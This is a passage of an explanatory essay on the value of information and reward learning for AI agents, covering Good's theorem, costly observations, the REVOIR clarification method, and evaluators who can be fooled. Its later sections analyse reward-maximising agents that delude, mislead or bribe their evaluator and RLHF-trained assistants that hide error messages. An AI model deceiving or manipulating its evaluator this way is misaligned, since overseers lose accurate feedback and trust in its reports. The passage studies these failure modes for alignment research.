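The agent must also expect to update correctly and then act on the result. Skyrms gives two cases in which this fails. In one, a captor is about to insert a worm into a prisoner's brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. In the other, a compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. Both people have good reason to decline free evidence. Cohen's agent guards against the loser's problem by fixing its policy at the start, as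 long as it carries the policy out.

Graves extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as when a host glimpses the guest's face by candlelight and becomes fairly confident, but not certain, that she winced. Skyrms shows that the result depends on whether the agent trusts its later beliefs. Conditional on its later probability for some claim being 0.8, its present probability for that claim should also be 0.8. It follows that the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals its present one. On the number line, the probability of U₊ goes to 1 or to 0 with equal chances, so the average is the one half it started from. A host who expects two glasses of wine to make them surer that the guest loves chilli, whatever she says, violates this condition, so the change in their beliefs doesn't count as learning.

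Looking must not itself reduce utility, and it must leave the available actions as good as they were. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. A host with a single truffle has the same problem, since serving it on Monday to find out whether the guest likes truffles leaves none for Tuesday. Knowledge can also make an action worse without using anything up. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography can find out who the villain is before choosing between them. That would ruin the novel, so the reader rightly prefers to choose without the information. The number-line evaluator cares only about which states the agent visits, so the agent's knowledge cannot by itself make an outcome worse for her.

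Finally, the rewards and the rest of the problem must not depend on whether the agent uses the rewards. Suppose the evaluator reports honestly to agents that follow a fixed sequence, but always sends positive numbers to agents that respond to her. Her honest reports would have been worth 5 to the agent, but any policy that responds to her receives the same reward under both utility functions and scores 0.

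In Schwarz's example, the reaction comes from a reliable predictor, who fills two boxes according to whether she expects you to look out of the window to check for rain. If she expects you to look, she puts $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she doesn't, she puts $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, worth $1 on average. If you do look, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which from your present point of view is worth 50 cents on average. You therefore do better by not looking, even though looking costs nothing directly and the weather has no bearing on which box to take.

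This calculation uses *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what it would cause. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem also fails under *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what you should expect given that you perform it. His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a visible box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if an experimenter predicted that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. In the variant, the experimenter first offers to let you look inside the opaque box, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. If you looked, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, because you would already know what the opaque box held. Agreeing to look is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, so a follower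 of evidential decision theory declines the offer.

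## Deciding what a test action or a question is worth

On the number line with an even prior and exact reports, the agent can use its first move as a test without losing any utility on average. This changes if the agent thinks one utility function is more likely than the other, or if the evaluator's reports contain errors. A test may then lose more utility than the agent can gain from it.

### When one utility function is more likely

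Let p be the probability of U₊, and suppose the agent has two moves. A first move to state a adds a under U₊ and takes away a under U₋, so on average it is worth (2p − 1)a. If a is not 0, the report reveals the function. The agent then goes to 10 under U₊ and to 0 under U₋, which adds 10p on average. The whole policy is worth

10p + (2p − 1)a.

If p is below one half, the second term is negative and grows in size with a. Every state from 1 to 10 reveals the function equally well, so the agent should test by moving to 1, which loses the least. This policy is worth 12p − 1. An agent that ignores rewards can do no better than stay at 0, which is worth 0, so testing is better only if p exceeds 1/12. An agent that gives U₊ a probability of 0.1 gains 0.2 on average by testing, while one that gives it 0.05 loses 0.4.

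The threshold depends on the size of the smallest informative test. If the evaluator did not notice moves to states below 5, that test would be a move to 5. The policy would then be worth 20p − 5, which is positive only if p exceeds 1/4.

The horizon matters too, because the agent tests once but uses the result on every later move. With T moves, testing at the start is worth 10p(T − 1) + 2p − 1, which is positive when p exceeds 1/(10T − 8). The threshold is 1/92 with ten moves and 1/992 with a hundred.

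If p is at least one half, the agent should start by going to 10, whether or not it intends to respond to the reward. Always going to 10 is worth 40p − 20 over two moves. Going to 10 and then responding to the reward is worth 30p − 10, which is 10(1 − p) more. At p = 0.9, responding raises the expected utility from 16 to 17.

Knowing the function before the second move is worth 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. An agent that expects high numbers to be good learns the function by going to 10, which it would do anyway. But an agent that expects them to be bad would rather stay at 0, where the reward is the same under both functions, so it can learn only by making a move that it expects to be slightly harmful.

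### When the reports contain errors

Return to the even prior, and suppose the evaluator reports only the sign of the change in her utility and gets it wrong with probability q. An agent that goes to 10 after a positive report and to 0 after a negative one now goes to 10 with probability 1 − q under U₊ and with probability q under U₋. Its expected utility is

0.5 × 10(1 − q) − 0.5 × 10q = 5(1 − 2q).

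This is 5 if she makes no mistakes, 4 if she is wrong one time in ten, and 0 if her reports are no better than a coin toss. If she is wrong 70% of the time, an agent that trusts her averages −2. An agent that knew the error rate would do the opposite of what her reports suggest and average 2.

The stronger the prior, the more accurate a report must be to have any value. Suppose p is 0.9 and the evaluator is wrong 20% of the time. A negative report lowers the probability of U₊ only to about 0.69, so the agent should still go to 10, and the report is worth nothing. In general, for p of at least one half, the report is worth 10(1 − p − q) if q is below 1 − p, and nothing otherwise.

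So far, a small test has been as informative as a large one, but a large test is more informative if the evaluator's report contains a random error. Suppose she reports the true change in her utility plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. After a move to 1, the true change is 1 or −1, so the error often gives the report the wrong sign. This rarely happens after a move to 10.

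| First move | Chance that the sign is wrong | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 16% | 3.41 |
| 10 | 2% | 4.77 |

All three first moves were worth 5 without the noise. Once noise is added, the agent should make the largest move, because the prior is even and a larger test loses no more on average.

If the agent expects high numbers to be bad, it has to weigh a clearer report against the utility it expects to lose on the first move. At p = 0.4, each extra unit of the first move lowers expected utility by 0.2. Without noise, moving to 1 would be the best test. With noise, that move loses 0.2 and improves the second move by only about 0.16, so it is slightly worse than staying at 0. The best first move with noise is 8, which makes the policy worth about 1.87. Moving to 10 gives a clearer report but makes the policy worth only 1.78.

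### Questions with a price

An agent can sometimes ask a question instead of trying something and watching the reaction. The host can call the guest before shopping. The call takes up the guest's time but doesn't risk spoiling dinner. The agent should ask if the value of information outweighs the burden of asking.

The value of information depends on what the agent would otherwise have learned. With two moves and an even prior, the number-line agent averages 10 if it knows the utility function from the start, 5 if it learns the function from the first reward, and 0 if no reward arrives in time. Asking the evaluator for her function before the first move is therefore worth 10 if she would otherwise report nothing until the end, and 5 if she would otherwise report truthfully after the first move.

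A common alternative is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, the average of log₂(1/probability) over the possibilities. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one *bit*. The *expected information gain* of a question is how much its answer is expected to reduce entropy.

Information gain can rank questions very differently from the value of information. Suppose the host can serve peanut curry or roast chicken. The guest's utility is 6 for the chicken and either 8 or 12 for the curry, with equal probability. Asking her which it is yields one bit about her utility function, the most a question with two possible answers can yield. But the host should serve the curry in either case, so the question's value of information is zero.

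Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that she is allergic to peanuts, which would make the curry worth −1,000. Asking about the allergy yields only about 0.08 bits of information, because the host is already almost sure of the answer. Without asking, the curry is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the host should serve the chicken. After asking, the host can serve the curry 99 times out of 100 and the chicken otherwise, for an average of 9.96. The question is worth 9.96 − 6 = 3.96, although it reduces uncertainty by less than a tenth as much.

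### Rewards that cost something to observe

Measuring the evaluator's rewards may itself be expensive. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared at a workshop in 2016, gives the example of a clinical trial, where the rewards are patients' outcomes and measuring them requires expensive tests. At each step, the paper's agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to see the resulting reward. Every reward counts towards the agent's total, whether or not the agent sees it.

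In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. Ordinarily, the agent sometimes tries an option that looks inferior in order to learn about it. When observing a reward carries a penalty, trying an option for this reason makes sense only if the agent also accepts the penalty and observes the result.

When each observation reduces the agent's reward by a fixed amount, the best strategy is to observe at the start and then stop permanently. If the agent doesn't observe at some step, it knows no more at the next step and has less time left to use an answer, so an observation that wasn't worthwhile before isn't worthwhile later. Telling two similar options apart also loses more reward than in an ordinary bandit, because each observation carries the same fixed loss however small the difference between the options. In the worst case, the agent's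 loss over n steps grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit.

Working out when to stop observing is hard. For K options that either pay out or don't, an exact calculation over n steps has to cover on the order of n^(2K) states of knowledge. One experiment by Krueger and colleagues had six options and 10,000 steps, which would give about 10⁴⁸ states. A simple shortcut is to value each observation as if it were the last, but they warn this makes the agent stop too early. One more observation usually does not change which option looks best, so by itself it appears to be worth little or nothing.

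The number line with an even prior gives an extreme example of this. Suppose the evaluator's sign reports are wrong 30% of the time, and the agent can request several independent reports between its first and second moves. One report is worth 2. A second report adds nothing, because it either agrees with the first or brings the probabilities back to even, and the agent gains nothing by changing its plan in either case. With three reports, the agent can follow the majority, which is right 78.4% of the time, and its expected utility rises to 2.84. If each report reduces utility by 0.1, the agent should request all three, but an agent that values them one at a time stops after the first.

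Krueger and colleagues tried a rule that looks further ahead. The agent estimates how many observations in a row would bring the second-best option level with the best, and multiplies this number by the price of an observation. It pays for an observation if the result is less than a set fraction of what it expects to lose by committing now. In their experiments, this rule never quite beat the best of the other methods, but its performance varied less with the price.

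In problems where the agent moves between states, the value of an observation also depends on the state in which the agent makes it. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so learning how good that position is cannot help a player choose a move. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a Y-shaped environment with a long stem that the agent has to pass through. The only rewards worth observing are at the ends of the two branches. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state did better there than methods that observed every state equally often. In a chain with a reward only at the end, the same methods observed too often and did worse. When the penalty for observing was high, an agent that never observed rewards did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and do not present these comparisons as a rigorous evaluation.

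Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, later recast the problem as planning over the agent's own state of knowledge. They also describe an environment that forks at the start, where the agent should observe every reward because each one bears on its first choice. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* by Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), the agent is penalized for observing the state of the world instead of the reward. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) concerns measurements that do harm later. For example, a guest who has answered too many questions may stop coming to dinner.

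Another line of work drops the assumption that the agent can always see a reward by accepting a penalty. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see rewards only under certain conditions, such as while a supervisor is present or after they press a button. The agent may have to plan several steps ahead to reach a state where it can see a reward, and some rewards may remain hidden whatever it does.

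*Optimism*, a popular approach to exploration, can fail in such settings. An optimistic agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried may be excellent, so it tries it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin farther away. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, and pushing the button incurs a loss. An optimistic agent thinks equally highly of both coins, so it takes the nearer one and never learns that the other is worth more. As on the number line with p below one half, the agent has to accept a small loss to find out what it should do.

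### Actions that the agent cannot undo

The number-line agent can test by acting because it can leave any state on its next move. Suppose instead that it must stay where its first move takes it for all T moves. With an even prior, every first move is then worth 0, because the agent learns the function too late to use it. An agent that asks first can go to 10 under U₊ and stay at 0 under U₋, for an average of 5T. The answer is therefore worth 5T, or 50 over ten moves, compared with 5 if the agent can move freely and the evaluator reports after each move.

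The same happens with other priors. At p = 0.9 and with ten moves, the answer is worth 1 if the agent can move freely and 10 if it cannot. When the agent cannot move freely, a mistake affects every move instead of only the first, because the agent can't correct it after seeing the reward. An agent should still sometimes do something irreversible without asking. At p = 0.999, the answer is worth only 0.1, so an agent that would lose 0.5 by asking should go to 10 without asking.

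These calculations matter in practice because people now use agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to take actions on computers. In the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe that such agents make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly, before a checker can catch them. They discuss a *shield*, a monitor that checks each proposed action against a formal specification and replaces unsafe ones. A shield can block harmful actions that the designers anticipated, such as certain irreversible commands. It usually cannot detect the agent's mistaken beliefs about what the user wants, so Lin and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the agent's uncertainty to decide when to intervene in those cases.

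### An assistant that decides whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that lets a language model decide whether to ask about an ambiguous request. One of its examples is "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*?", which could refer to the 1947 film or one of several remakes.

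In its basic form, the method has four steps:

1. The model lists several things the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and turns the scores into probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and rates how good the answer would be under each interpretation. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities and less any cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
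3. It proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the user's reply under every interpretation, updates the probabilities, and estimates how well it could then answer. Subtracting the cost of reading the question and writing the reply gives the value of asking.
4. It asks its best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting, and otherwise acts.

Suppose the model gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.6 and the remakes 0.4 in total. Naming the 1947 actor is worth 1 if the user meant that film and 0 otherwise, so answering now is worth 0.6. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is worth 1 minus the burden of the question. The model should ask if this burden is below 0.4.

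The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. The model can name the 1947 actor, which is right 60% of the time, and try again if the user sends a correction. If writing a correction is as much trouble for the user as answering a question, acting first is better, because the user has to write a correction only 40% of the time but would always have to answer the question. If each reduces the value of the result by 0.1, acting first is worth 0.96 and asking is worth 0.9. But if a wrong first attempt also did 0.5 worth of damage, acting first would be worth only 0.76, and the model should ask.

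### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on two tasks. The first, CondAmbigQA, contains 2,000 ambiguous questions with a separate reference answer for each meaning. A second language model plays the user and scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The first answer is final in one version of the task, while the other version lets the simulated user correct it up to five times.

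Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several other methods. In ReAct, a widely used approach, the model writes out its reasoning and then asks or answers, without calculating probabilities or costs. Entropy thresholding starts from the same kind of probabilities as REVOIR, but asks until its uncertainty falls below a fixed level. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that values a question by its expected information gain. It replaces the rating of an answer with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an interpretation, which makes reducing entropy the goal.

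With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave better final answers than the ReAct methods. REIGN and entropy thresholding came close, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer under ReAct did not make it better at deciding when to ask. Above a low level of reasoning, it asked very few questions.

The differences in answer quality are often small. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly scored 0.495, and a version that had seen the correct answer and restated it in its own words scored 0.619. REVOIR scored 0.540 with about three questions per conversation, while ReAct scored 0.541 with about four. A version of ReAct that takes a vote among 20 attempts scored 0.564, but it processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR in its most compute-heavy setting. REVOIR's main advantage on this task is that it needs fewer questions to give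 answers of similar quality.

REVOIR's cost function penalizes a message only if it exceeds a word limit, which in the main experiments was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Any expected improvement, however small, is therefore enough for REVOIR to ask a short question. A user who disliked interruptions would need a different cost function.

The possibility of corrections had the effect one would expect from the *Miracle on 34th St* example. The following figures are averages per conversation for Llama-3.1-8B, with the highest word limits for REVOIR and REIGN.

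| Method | Questions if the answer is final | Questions if the user can correct | Corrections | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |
| REIGN | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 10.21 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 |

REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions when it could rely on corrections, and its answers were slightly better. The user's total effort also fell with REVOIR but rose with the other methods. Under the strictest word limits, however, total effort with REVOIR rose from 1.94 to 2.24, because it had already been asking few questions.

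Unexpectedly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat all the methods that could ask questions when it reasoned at more than the minimal level and answered directly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that its answers tended to cover many interpretations, for example by listing the Santa from each version of the film. Like the roast chicken, such an answer is a compromise that is acceptable whatever the user meant, so asking a question can improve it less. The scoring did not penalise length, so the result may overstate how much users would like these answers.

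### Results on household tasks

In the second task, ADAPT, the assistant prepares breakfast in a text-based simulation of a home with more than 230 objects. The simulated user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the assistant satisfies. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-70B. "Familiar users" are those whose profiles were available for training or as examples.

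| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Always asking | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Never asking | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |

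Reflection-DPO fine-tunes a model (trains it further) to ask useful questions. REVOIR scored 13 to 15 percentage points higher with about a fifth as many questions and no extra training. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the paper that introduced ADAPT. They also made REVOIR ask all its questions before it started cooking, although the other methods could ask along the way.

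The result for familiar users needs some care because the example profiles REVOIR received were those users' true preferences, including those of the user it was serving. The 56.0% for new users is a fairer measure, and the 49.5% without examples is fairer still for comparison with a method that starts with no information about anyone. Both are above Reflection-DPO's 42.9%.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the rule for asking. These REVOIR scores are for a version that gives each possible preference its own probability. Another version, which used the same rule but gave probabilities to complete lists of preferences, satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences without examples. That was no better than ReAct, which asked about as many questions. The value-of-information calculation seems to help only if the model represents uncertainty well. REVOIR with examples also beat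 the assistant that always asks, which had the answers to 22 questions, so some of its advantage must come from how it used information, not only from which questions it chose.

### What simulated users leave out

REVOIR relies on the language model's own judgement of how likely each interpretation is, so if those probabilities are wrong, its estimate of a question's value will be wrong too. Such judgements may be unreliable. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

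REVOIR also looks only one question ahead because it assumes that it will act as soon as it has the answer, a limitation that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. It can therefore undervalue questions that are useful only in combination, like the second and third reports on the number line.

In both tasks, language models played users with exact preferences. In the first task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user less cooperative by having it brush off one in five requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's answers were still the best or very close to it, even though its model of the user did not account for such replies, so it can tolerate some error in that model.

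They also asked nine people to read recorded conversations from the first task and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These judgements matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, including 64 of the 71 answers it accepted but only 8 of the 18 it rejected. Six of the ten rejected answers that people accepted looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore correct fewer mistakes than the simulated ones did, and an assistant that counts on their corrections would then ask too few questions.

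## Reading rewards that can be mistaken or manipulated

Suppose the host serves a mushroom stew and the guest, who mistakes the mushrooms for lamb, gives it nine out of ten. Her honest score is good evidence that she likes lamb but poor evidence that she likes mushrooms. The earlier examples mostly avoided this problem because the evaluator knew which state the agent had reached. They also gave the agent no way to change the evaluator's reports. An agent that can change those reports may manipulate them so that it learns whichever utility function is easiest to satisfy.

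### How Cohen's agent interprets a reward

The agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* doesn't know what the evaluator believed about the initial state, so it gives some probability to every prior that a computer could calculate. The agent assumes the evaluator updates her prior by Bayes' rule as she sees each action and observation, then draws one sequence of states at random from her beliefs and reports that sequence's utility.

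Write b(s′) for the probability she gives to the sequence s′. If her utility function is U, the probability that she reports r is

P(r | U, b) = the sum of b(s′) over all sequences s′ with U(s′) = r.

For example, suppose the guest believes with probability 0.7 that she ate lamb, which is worth 9 to her, and with probability 0.3 that she ate mushrooms, which are worth 2. She then reports 9 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. A host who knows what she believes can infer her tastes from her reports. Cohen's agent has to make this inference for every prior she might have and weight the results by how likely each prior is.

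The agent's objective depends on the true states, not on the reward, so the mushroom stew counts as 2 even when the guest scores it 9.

### An evaluator who is easy to fool

Cohen gave an example in the discussion of his post. The agent is almost certain that the world is in state A and that it knows the evaluator's utility function. The evaluator assigns a probability of 1/9 to A and 8/9 to A″, which looks the same as A. The best state is C, which is worth 10 for each step the agent spends there. Another state, BC, looks exactly like C but is worth −1 per step.

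The following rules are a reconstruction of how the actions work, chosen to reproduce Cohen's figures:

- *Attempt* leads from A or A″ to C or B with equal chances. B is worth −1 and looks different from C.
- *Delude* leads from A to A′, which also looks like A. In A″ it has no effect.
- *Attempt* leads from A′ to BC every time.
- *Stay* keeps the world where it is, and *go* leads from B to D.

The states A, A′, A″ and D are all worth 0.

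Suppose the agent chooses *delude* and then *attempt*. The world moves to A′ and then to BC, and the evaluator sees something that looks like C. By her calculation, the probability of starting in A and reaching BC was 1/9, and the probability of starting in A″ and reaching C was 8/9 × 1/2 = 4/9. She therefore gives C a probability of 4/5 and BC a probability of 1/5. Her average reward is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8

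a step, although the true utility is −1 a step. Over ten steps, the two main policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Expected total reward | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| *Attempt*, then *stay* in C or *go* from B | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| *Delude*, *attempt*, then *stay* | 70.2 | −9 |

An agent that maximised reward would delude the evaluator. Cohen's agent makes the honest attempt, because a high reward for a bad state adds nothing to its objective. The deception works even though the evaluator sees the agent choose *delude*, because she is initially wrong about where she is and thinks the action probably did nothing.

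Cohen says this reasoning also applies when the agent is unsure of the utility function, if a state looks like one thing but has the utility of another under many candidate functions, and the evaluator considers such states unlikely.

### Whether Cohen's agent would deceive

Cohen conjectures that his agent will not try to deceive the evaluator. The delusion example supports part of this conjecture, because the agent gains nothing from a reward in itself. Cohen's other reason, that a well-informed evaluator gives more informative rewards, is harder to assess.

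*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) represents decision problems as diagrams of cause and effect. It uses the rule that if a signal can affect the agent's objective only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the signal is to make it more informative about something else. Rewards in Cohen's construction are such a signal, because they affect the state only by changing what the agent does next.

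However, a reward can be very informative about the evaluator's utility function even when she is completely wrong about the state. Take the two-move number line, with a probability of 0.05 that high numbers are good. The honest test with the smallest expected loss is moving to 1, and the best policy that starts this way is worth −0.4, so the agent should stay at 0. Now add an action that leaves the agent at 0 while the display shows 10. The evaluator fully believes the display, and the agent knows this. She reports 10 if she likes high numbers and −10 if she does not, so the agent learns her utility function without the loss it would expect from a real test. It can then go to 10 if she likes high numbers and stay at 0 otherwise. This policy is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent should use the false display.

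Cohen's construction seems to allow this case. The evaluator only needs a prior under which the action leads to 10, while the agent knows that it leads to a look-alike state worth 0. The agent in this example deceives her because showing her a false 10 is an easier test than visiting a real one, not because it wants a higher reward. The conjecture therefore appears to need the further condition that no false picture the agent could show her is a better test than the honest alternatives. The agent wouldn't need the false picture if it could ask her what she would think of reaching 10.

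One reader of Cohen's post was suspicious of the proposal for a different reason. It is hard to define who the evaluator is, and hard to agree even informally on what counts as deceiving someone less capable than oneself. The reader feared that wrong definitions would make the agent optimise for the wrong thing. Cohen replied that nobody needs a mathematical description of the evaluator, because a real one can sit at a computer, look at the history and enter rewards. Cohen also replied that the agent does not use the concept of deception. The concept appears only in arguments about what the agent will do, so a bad definition would undermine those arguments without changing the agent's behaviour.

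This answers the worry that the agent will exploit a flawed definition. But the conjecture is a claim about deception, so people who define deception differently may disagree about whether it is true. Another participant in the discussion did not claim to believe the conjecture and said only that the agent's behaviour was interesting and open to analysis.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

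*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives precise definitions for one common setting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. In a simple version, people compare pairs of behaviours, an algorithm infers a utility function from their choices, and further training adjusts a policy to do well by that function. The standard algorithm assumes that the people see everything that happens.

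Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees only some observations and forms beliefs about the sequence of states behind them. She tends to choose the behaviour with the higher expected utility under those beliefs. If each state always produces the same observation, the standard algorithm learns how good each sequence looks to her instead of how good it is. A sequence's *overestimation error* is how far its apparent utility exceeds its true utility, and its *underestimation error* is how far its apparent utility falls below its true utility. Each error is 0 if there is no gap in that direction.

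Lang and colleagues then define two faults relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better.
- *Overjustification* means that it has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worse.

They prove that when the standard method goes wrong by favoring a policy that looks optimal but is not, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that does not look optimal. The proof again requires each state to produce a fixed observation.

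An assistant that installs software can show both faults. In one example, it can hide the error messages from a failed installation. A user who sees nothing about the package in the log may think the assistant never tried to install it. If she isn't suspicious enough, training favours hiding errors. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A user who is too suspicious of silence may reward the assistant for printing a long log, although she would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

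In Cohen's example, the policy that starts with *delude* shows deceptive inflation. Its apparent utility is 70.2 and its true utility is −9, so its overestimation error is 79.2, while the honest policy has none. The false display on the number line is a less clear case. If the evaluator dislikes high numbers, the display makes the agent look worse than it is, so it isn't deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues have a broader term, "misleading", for behaviour that increases either overestimation or underestimation error, and this covers the display.

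### Using what the evaluator believes

Lang and colleagues also ask how much an algorithm could learn if it knew and accounted for the evaluator's beliefs. Her choices then determine her utility function except for a constant and a remainder that they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity, unlike the constant, can affect which policy is best.

For example, suppose the log shows the same success message whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and the user thinks the two equally likely. Her choices imply that the message is worth 6 to her on average. She may value both outcomes at 6, or she may value success at 10 with errors visible and 2 with errors suppressed, or the reverse. All three possibilities would lead her to make the same choices, so more comparisons of this kind won't distinguish them. Yet the assistant ought to leave errors visible in the second case and suppress them in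 the third.

Formally, the ambiguity consists of every change to the utility function that keeps it a sum of rewards for individual states and averages to zero under the user's beliefs, whatever she observes. The example with the long log has no ambiguity, so an algorithm that knows the user's beliefs can work out what she wants.

Cohen's evaluator would reveal more than this user because she reports the utility of one sampled sequence, not an average. Over many similar installations, a mixture of tens and twos would show that the two outcomes differ in value. The proportions would also show which outcome had which value, unless she thought the two equally likely. A human evaluator probably gives something closer to an average, so Cohen's model may lead the agent to expect more information than a person's rewards contain.

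Lang and colleagues tested the idea on the two software examples, with a simulated evaluator and two settings for each example. The standard method found the optimal policy in none of the four cases. A version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three and failed in the fourth because of ambiguity. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The problems were very small, and the algorithm knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. However, Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs leads only to a small error in the inferred utility function.

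This model requires the evaluator to have beliefs about complete sequences of states, which people do not usually form. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot is holding a ball. The utility of a sequence is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator likes that feature. She judges what she sees in the same way, but uses the strengths she believes are present.

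One of their examples comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball while evaluators watched on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. An algorithm that takes this feedback at face value learns to put the hand in front of the ball. If it had information about what the evaluators believed, it could correctly attribute the feedback to grasping.

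False beliefs therefore do not prevent the agent from learning what the evaluator values, if it knows what those beliefs are. Her beliefs must also vary enough between videos. Suppose she cares whether the robot holds the ball and whether the ball is undamaged. Whenever she thinks the robot is holding the ball, she also thinks the ball is undamaged, and she scores the video 8. The agent cannot tell how much of the 8 is for holding the ball, so it does not know what she would think of a robot that holds the ball and crushes it. If she also scores a video of an untouched ball at 3, the agent can infer that holding the ball is worth 5.

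Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the feedback leaves no ambiguity of this kind. They prove that a model is complete if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believes she has seen. They also allow the observations to come from simulations that probe the evaluator's opinion of particular situations. On the number line, the agent could get the same information from a display of 10 that the evaluator knew to be hypothetical, provided she scored it as she would a real visit.

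Designers are unlikely to know a person's beliefs, or even her full set of features. Lang and Forré therefore study models that *cover* the true one, meaning that they can represent every combination of utility function and feedback compatible with the true model. If a covering model is also complete, designers can use it instead of the true model to infer her utility function. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, whose internal representations may contain the features that people use. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical.

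### A bribe on the number line

So far the evaluator's reports have reflected her beliefs. Now suppose that in the two-move number-line example with an even prior, the agent can change the reports directly by paying a bribe before its first move. The bribe reduces utility by 1 under either function and makes every report positive.

Suppose an agent adopts whichever utility function the reports indicate and scores its whole path by that function. If it bribes the evaluator and goes to 10 twice, the reports indicate U₊, and it scores the path at 20 − 1 = 19. If it learns honestly by moving to 5 and then following the report, it scores the path at 15 or −5, an average of 5. The agent therefore chooses to bribe the evaluator.

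| Policy | Total under U₊ | Total under U₋ | Agent's own count | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, then go to 10 twice | 19 | −21 | 19 | −1 |
| Go to 5, then follow the report | 15 | −5 | 5 | 5 |

Judged by the original prior, the bribe leaves the agent 6 worse off than honest learning. The agent would pay any price below 15 for the bribe, because it would still value the bribe at more than 5 after subtracting the price.

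An agent that interprets the reports correctly declines to bribe the evaluator. A bribed evaluator gives a positive report under both utility functions, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each function at one half. Every path then has an average utility of 0, and paying the bribe reduces this to −1.

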